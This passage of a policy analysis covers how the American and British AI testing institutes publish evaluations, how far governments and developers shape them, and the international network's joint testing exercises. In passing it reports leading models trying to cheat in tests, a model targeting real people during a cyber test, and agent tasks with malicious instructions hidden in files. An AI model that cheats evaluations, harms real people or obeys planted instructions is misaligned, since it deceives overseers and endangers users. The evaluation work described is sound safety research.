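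For Chinese models, any pause was short. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out 38 days after the Journal's story and nine days after CAISI had finished the work. The administration did not complete its framework for covered models until August, so officials released the assessment before agencies had finished carrying out the executive order. The instruction may never have applied to Chinese models, or somebody may have made an exception. Budd's letter may have helped, since he had praised this kind of report, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

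ABC News is right that no new report devoted to an American model has appeared, but the gap began long before the June instruction. The last such report on NIST's list is the joint test of OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and published only a handful. The instruction therefore changed less for outsiders than the headlines suggest. It may have stopped reports that CAISI was about to publish, but nobody outside the government can tell how many.

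Some results for American models do appear, but as points of comparison. For example, CAISI's figures on how well Mythos Preview writes attack code are in the GLM-5.2 assessment, where a customer choosing between two American models is unlikely to look.

The institute also seems to have stopped publishing findings on political content. In December 2025 it measured how often Kimi K2 Thinking repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points. Khanna complains that the latest evaluations leave such results out, and the subjects they cover support his complaint. The GLM-5.2 summary covers capabilities, safeguards and security, and the next two assessments cover only hacking.

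This omission is odd because, under Trump's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study Chinese models for censorship and party talking points and publish the results "as appropriate". That wording gives officials discretion, so they may not have disobeyed the plan. But fear of cyber-attacks or biological weapons can't explain the omission, because knowing how often a chatbot repeats party talking points doesn't help anyone carry out an attack. CAISI may have been short of staff, or officials may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, but both explanations are guesses.

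### The British institute

The UK institute has no more legal independence than the American one. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so a minister could tell it to stop publishing at any time. Ministers promised an arm's-length body in 2024, but the government has not set one up.

The institute also has close ties to the centre of government. Transformer reports that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and that in September 2025 the institute appointed an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency.

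The British institute has nevertheless published much more than its American counterpart, including about American models. Its trends report of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 frontier models, according to the regulatory news service MLex. In 2026 it published findings about the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and about how often leading American models tried to cheat in its tests.

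The AI Security Institute has also published its own failures. In August it disclosed the cyber test in which Mythos 5 had targeted real people, and MLex reported that the institute had changed its testing procedures as a result. The disclosure was embarrassing, but it gave other testers a reason to check their own procedures.

Transformer reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none that CAISI found. It takes this as a sign that the British testers have been more adept. That may be true, but the developers write these documents and choose what to include, and CAISI may have asked for less public credit during the pause. CAISI can find flaws, since OpenAI credited it with finding two in ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

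### What developers can keep out of British reports

In an early statement of its methods, the British institute said it would publish only some of its results and would withhold proprietary or security-sensitive details. Companies presumably have some say over what appears, since they know best which details are trade secrets. It is less clear whether a company can ask the institute to withhold a result that is merely embarrassing.

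Companies also have informal influence because they control access to their models. A developer can't stop the British government from publishing a report it dislikes, but it can give the institute less help with its next model. The institute mostly left models unnamed in its trends report, which may have made companies more comfortable with the findings. Readers could learn that one model's biological safeguards took far longer to break than another's, but not which companies had made those models.

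The AI Security Institute also works with the companies whose models it tests. Its research agreement with Google DeepMind provides for joint publications. Co-authors normally have to agree on a text, so Google DeepMind presumably has a say in those papers.

Both institutes let developers help with the science of testing. Microsoft signed agreements with both in May 2026, and its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes research to strengthen test methods as well as evaluations of models. Microsoft knows a lot about how AI systems fail in practice, but it is also helping to design tests that may be used on its own models. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that reliance on voluntary cooperation affects the design of evaluations as well as access to models.

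Staff often come from the same companies. Leung used to work at OpenAI, as did Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety. A ban on hiring from developers would remove this link but would also exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model.

The British institute doesn't appear to be controlled by developers. It has reported breaking the safeguards of every system it has tested, a finding no developer would have chosen to publicize. Any influence developers have is more likely to affect what the institute leaves out, such as a model's name or a comparison that would send customers to a rival. The institute could reduce suspicion by stating in each report whether the developer reviewed the text and what kinds of material the developer asked to remove.

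### Secrecy and its costs

Some findings should stay secret, at least for a while. Publishing a working method for getting past a model's safeguards would help attackers until the developer fixed the problem. Test questions should stay private too. An institute can withhold all of this and still disclose that it tested a model and what overall score the model received.

The administration's own choices weaken the security argument for the pause. In September CAISI announced that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, was the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The announcement was useful to defenders, but attackers could also learn from it which model to download. If publishing capability scores is dangerous, reports on Chinese models should worry officials more than reports on closed American models, whose developers can at least watch for misuse.

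There is a more innocent reason to treat the two groups differently. CAISI can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, but it tests American developers' unreleased models because the developers share them in confidence. A company may hesitate to share a model if the government is likely to publish an unflattering report the week it launches.

That is a good argument for delaying publication. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software commonly tell the maker first, wait a fixed period such as 90 days, and then publish. The institutes could do the same with test results. They came close in 2024, when they published their joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after the model's release.

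Buyers probably lose the most when institutes don't publish their findings. CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, evaluate AI the government buys, but a hospital or local bank has to rely on what developers and private testers publish. Those sources can be good, but they can't draw on classified knowledge.

Researchers lose less, because the institute still publishes guidance on methods, but they also need results to see whether a method works. Having an earlier model's score for comparison helped the Japanese institute notice that its first score for GLM-5.3 was far too low.

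Legislators can ask for private briefings, but they can't easily use them in public debate. They also have to decide how much funding the institute's work deserves. At a House hearing in July, Jay Obernolte repeated his call for about $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is ten times the institute's current appropriation, and such an increase is harder to justify when most of the work is unpublished.

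### Would closeness to the White House help?

ABC News reports that some people argue a closer link to the president could bring the institute prominence and perhaps money. The argument is somewhat persuasive, because people close to the president seem to have had far more say than CAISI over Anthropic's models in June. Testers who work beside Kratsios and Cairncross are more likely to be heard in the next dispute. Leung's two jobs show that a technical expert can advise a head of government while the institute continues to publish.

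But if Lutnick did invite the two officials to co-manage CAISI in April, they already had a role in running it when he restricted the models, and its tests still had little influence on that decision. CAISI's expertise may have contributed as much as its connections to its later influence over Anthropic's repairs and its part in the framework for testing models before release.

The evidence on CAISI's funding is also mixed. Kratsios told the July hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" and that the government struggles to compete with private salaries. He wanted experts to join for "tours of duty". His support could help, but Congress sets the budget, and it has provided $10 million in each of the past three years. The executive branch can find smaller sums itself. Transformer reports a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund,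 which pays for upgrades to federal technology.

White House control could even make Congress less willing to provide funding. A Republican senator and a senior House Democrat have both complained about the limits on publication, and members may not want to pay for reports that they and their constituents can't read.

Obernolte's bill calls for a study of whether to move the institute out of NIST. According to Transformer's sources, some lawmakers have considered the Departments of Energy, War or State, partly because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety. Those departments also answer to the president, so a fixed term for the director would protect the testers more than moving the institute would. The protection would be stronger if Congress also required the institute to publish an unclassified summary of each evaluation by a set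 deadline, unless an official gave written reasons for withholding it.

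## How do the institutes share work across borders?

The British and American governments signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety on 1 April 2024, five months after setting up their institutes. According to the UK government's official summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes planned to develop a shared approach to testing, including methods and infrastructure, and to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They also planned to do research together, explore staff exchanges and share information from across their work.

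These were statements of intent, and the information sharing had to comply with "national laws and regulations, and contracts". The reference to contracts matters because each institute gets unreleased models under its own agreements with developers, and an institute that has promised a company confidentiality may not be able to tell the other what it found. Even so, the institutes went further than the memorandum required, and by the end of 2024 they had jointly tested two models before release, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

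### The joint test of Kimi K3

The 2026 joint test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 used UK AISI's simulated corporate network and CAISI's method for putting different models on one scale. The two institutes published the results under both names and did not say which of them had run which parts.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the institutes reported on it a week later. The way the model was hosted limited them to ExploitBench and ten attempts at the simulated network, each capped at 100 million tokens. They compared Kimi K3 with American closed models whose outer safeguards they had switched off. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests and clearly worse than the leading American models.

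Kimi K3's overall cyber score is less certain than the other models' scores because it is based on ExploitBench alone. The institutes' figures also vary slightly between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint report but 21.4% in an assessment CAISI published six days earlier. With only 41 tasks, chance or a small change in settings could explain the difference, and it doesn't affect the ranking.

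### The international network

On 21 November 2024, ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Governments had signed a statement at a summit in Seoul that May agreeing to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Germany and Italy also signed it, but the United States announced in September that Kenya would be the final member for the time being, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

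The United States was the first chair of the international AI safety network. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists three original subjects: the risks of synthetic content, tests of foundation models, and risk assessment for advanced systems. In December 2025, the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name omits "safety", a word the American institute had dropped from its own name six months earlier. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the renaming to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

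### Three joint exercises

The network has published three joint testing exercises, all from before the renaming.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | a pilot to compare methods | safeguards in ten languages, and hacking | agents in nine languages, and hacking |
| Led by | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages), Britain (hacking) | Singapore (languages), Britain (hacking) |
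| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (languages) | two unnamed models in each part |
| Material | three public benchmarks | over 6,000 newly translated prompts (languages) | 156 tasks per language, 119 hacking tasks |

In the pilot, the American institute asked Llama questions in 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes described the exercise as a way to explore methodological problems, not to produce new safety findings.

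*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the language part of the second exercise. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. On average, native speakers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, and every language came within about 10–15% of the English result. Answers in English were usually a little safer, but both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

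More than 80% of the mismatches between English and another language came from differences in what the model wrote, and the rest from how people judged it. Some prompts also meant different things in different countries. One was supposed to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so helping was harmless there. In Britain, where copyright lasts 70 years after the author's death, the same help could still be illegal.

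The institutes also checked whether a language model could replace the human judges. It disagreed with them on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, but on less than 5% of the answers in four of the ten languages. The most common disagreements were over answers in which the tested model gave a warning and then the harmful information anyway. In one example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's lock of hair. The AI judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, while the human judge rejected it because it made the test easier to do.

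### Testing agents in nine languages

The third exercise was harder to translate because agents use tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used simulated tools to prevent real harm. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but had a malicious instruction hidden in a file, or were vague enough that a careless agent might send private data to the wrong person.

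On average, the better model passed 46% of the tasks and the other passed 23%. The better model's pass rate ranged from about 33% to 57% depending on the language. A failure didn't always mean that the agent had done something dangerous, so the pass rates reflect competence as well as safety. In the vague tasks, an agent also failed if it couldn't work the tools, and in English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of harmless tasks.

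Translation also caused some failures. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could stop working. The samples were small, and each task was run only once. The better model passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. If the two sets of results were independent, the margin of error on that gap would be about 11 points either way, so the gap could be due to chance. Comparing the results task by task might narrow the margin, since both languages used the same tasks.

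In the hacking part, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia first ran the same baseline tests to make sure their setups matched. They then varied the settings. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool had little effect on the success rate, and doubling the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million brought almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues warn that this may not hold for more capable models, and the British institute's later work with Irregular suggests that it doesn't.

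Faults in the test environment were more of a problem, appearing in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this alone caused four failures in ten attempts. The report also contains an error. Its detailed results show that one model got worse as testers raised the temperature, a setting for how random its word choices are, but its closing summary attributes this to the other model.

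### Who designs the tests and who runs them

An institute can take part in a joint exercise without gaining the ability to repeat it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to record each member's role. Singapore and Britain led part of every exercise and ran models in all three, while the reports document no model runs by Kenya or Canada.

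Kenya's part did grow: in the second exercise its staff judged answers in Kiswahili, and for the third they also wrote ten new fraud tasks, on topics such as phishing and impersonation, which Singapore ran. An institute that relies on a partner to run its tests can raise a local danger that others had overlooked, but it may have to ask the partner to test the next model for it. In the third exercise the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff could see the errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the scoring tools, and India, where most speakers of the other two languages live, isn't a member.

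Adan and colleagues are cautious about the cause because the reports may leave out some of the participants' work and don't show whether Kenya or Canada wanted to run the models. Canada is a rich country, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation.

The United States did not take part in the third exercise, yet the hacking tests used CAISI's version of the Cybench challenges, which anyone can download. Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by the whole network, but smaller groups have continued to run joint tests. According to Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026*, South Korea and Singapore jointly tested agents on 12 realistic office and customer-service tasks and found that an agent could complete a task and still mishandle the data.

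### Agreed practices and open questions

In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*:

- decide what an evaluation is for before running it
- explain the methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- match the elicitation to the purpose, whether that is best-case or everyday performance
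- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts
- describe each evaluation separately
- write headline findings that non-specialists can understand
- make results robust, and include estimates of uncertainty
- consider different languages and cultures

Few researchers would object to any of these points, and the list would be more useful if it settled harder choices, but it does give outsiders a standard for judging the institutes. The network's third exercise falls short on the second point, because nobody can repeat a test exactly without knowing which models it used.

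The members did not settle whether every test should begin with a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, or what testers should prioritise when money and time are short. They also left open which details testers should publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to assess a complete AI system, with its tools and filters, instead of only the model.

Three members have since proposed answers, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. France's institute would start with light tests and test further only where the first results could change a decision. Singapore's recommends testing in realistic environments and measuring both the result and how the system reached it. Canada's favours being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, with "selective disclosure" for hazardous datasets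 and working jailbreaks.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed a best-practice guide in July 2026 that covers less than these discussions did. The guide leaves out attacks on safeguards, most of the problems specific to testing agents, and the interpretation of results. Members plan to pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance.

### What crosses a border, and what doesn't

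Some kinds of work are much easier to share than others.

| What an institute could share | How easily | Main barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | very easily, and most are public | classification, if a method reveals what a government knows |
| Software | easily, if anyone can download it | export rules on some unpublished hacking tools |
| Tasks | with care | classification, and the risk that answers leak into training data |
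| Results | easily for public models, less so for unreleased ones | company confidentiality |
| Access to a model | with difficulty | the developer's consent, and sometimes export rules |

The institutes already share methods and software freely. The network's guide builds on NIST's draft on benchmarks, and the network ran its exercises with two testing toolkits, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Chinese company of the same name.

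Only some members of the network can probably share classified tasks and results with each other. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which gives them established ways to exchange secrets. The other six members don't, so an American test based on secret knowledge of chemical weapons would be much harder to share with Kenya or Singapore than with Britain.

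Company confidentiality limits what institutes can share, even between close allies. This helps explain why the network has mostly tested open-weight models, which every member can download without asking the developer. For closed models, the simplest solution is for each institute to make its own arrangements with developers. Besides the British agreements described earlier, the AI Security Institute has a similar memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian developer. These direct agreements mean the institute doesn't need CAISI to pass on a model, but American developers must still obey American export rules when they deal with British testers.

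### Did the June 2026 order cut off the British institute?

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June, as worded, covered the British institute's non-American staff. But Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, so the institute, which had helped test Fable 5, most likely lost access that evening.

There is no public confirmation that it did, or any sign of an exemption for allied governments. Public accounts of the partners allowed back on 26 June mention American companies and federal agencies. Unless the British institute was among them, it would have had to wait until the order ended four days later.

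The institute was running cyber tests on Mythos 5 in July, so any interruption was short. The larger problem is that a British agreement with an American company gives no protection against a letter from the US commerce secretary.

Britain was looking for other partners before the order. In April, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said the country would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). She said many countries wanted to learn from the institute, whose evaluation of Mythos had attracted interest abroad. These partnerships could spread British testing methods but can't replace access to American models.

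### Common measurement and foreign regulation

The US institute has two international jobs that may conflict. It helps other countries agree on how to measure AI, and NIST also expects it to guard American technology against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) presents the network as a place to "advocate for U.S. interests". The agency wants technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

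The EU's AI Office, another member of the network, is a regulator, so a shared testing method may later be used to produce evidence in an enforcement case. An American company would find it harder to dispute a test that its own government helped design. The network's guide already refers to the EU's code of practice, which calls for valid and reproducible evaluations.

Common methods could also reduce the burden the Americans object to. If governments accepted the same tests, a developer might need to run them only once, which would address Nick Clegg's complaint about separate demands in every country. Two governments can agree on a model's score and still disagree about whether the law should require anything because of it.

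So far the second view fits the record better. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and the network's guidance draws mainly on NIST's. There is no public evidence that the Americans have blocked a method because a regulator might use it. But the network's guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, which is the stage where a conflict is most likely. The Commission's enforcement powers also date only from August 2026, and its first case against an American developer would be a much harder test of the cooperation.

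The AI Office has played a modest part in the joint testing exercises. It was one of three members that ran the hacking tests in the third exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Adan and colleagues found no record that it had designed any part of an exercise.

### China's absence

China is not a member of the network, although it attended the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called it "notable by its absence" from the founding members. China's closest equivalent to the institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of existing universities and research bodies formed in early 2025. An invitation is unlikely while the United States is a member, because NIST has stated that it aims to counter authoritarian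 influence.

The institutes can test China's open-weight models without its help, as they did for their reports on DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. China's help would be more useful when they find a problem. When the British and American testers published their warning about Kimi K3, the network had no Chinese member that could take the findings to Moonshot. Leaving China out of the network protects sensitive tasks and discussions, but Chinese testers can still download the network's guide and much of the software its members use.
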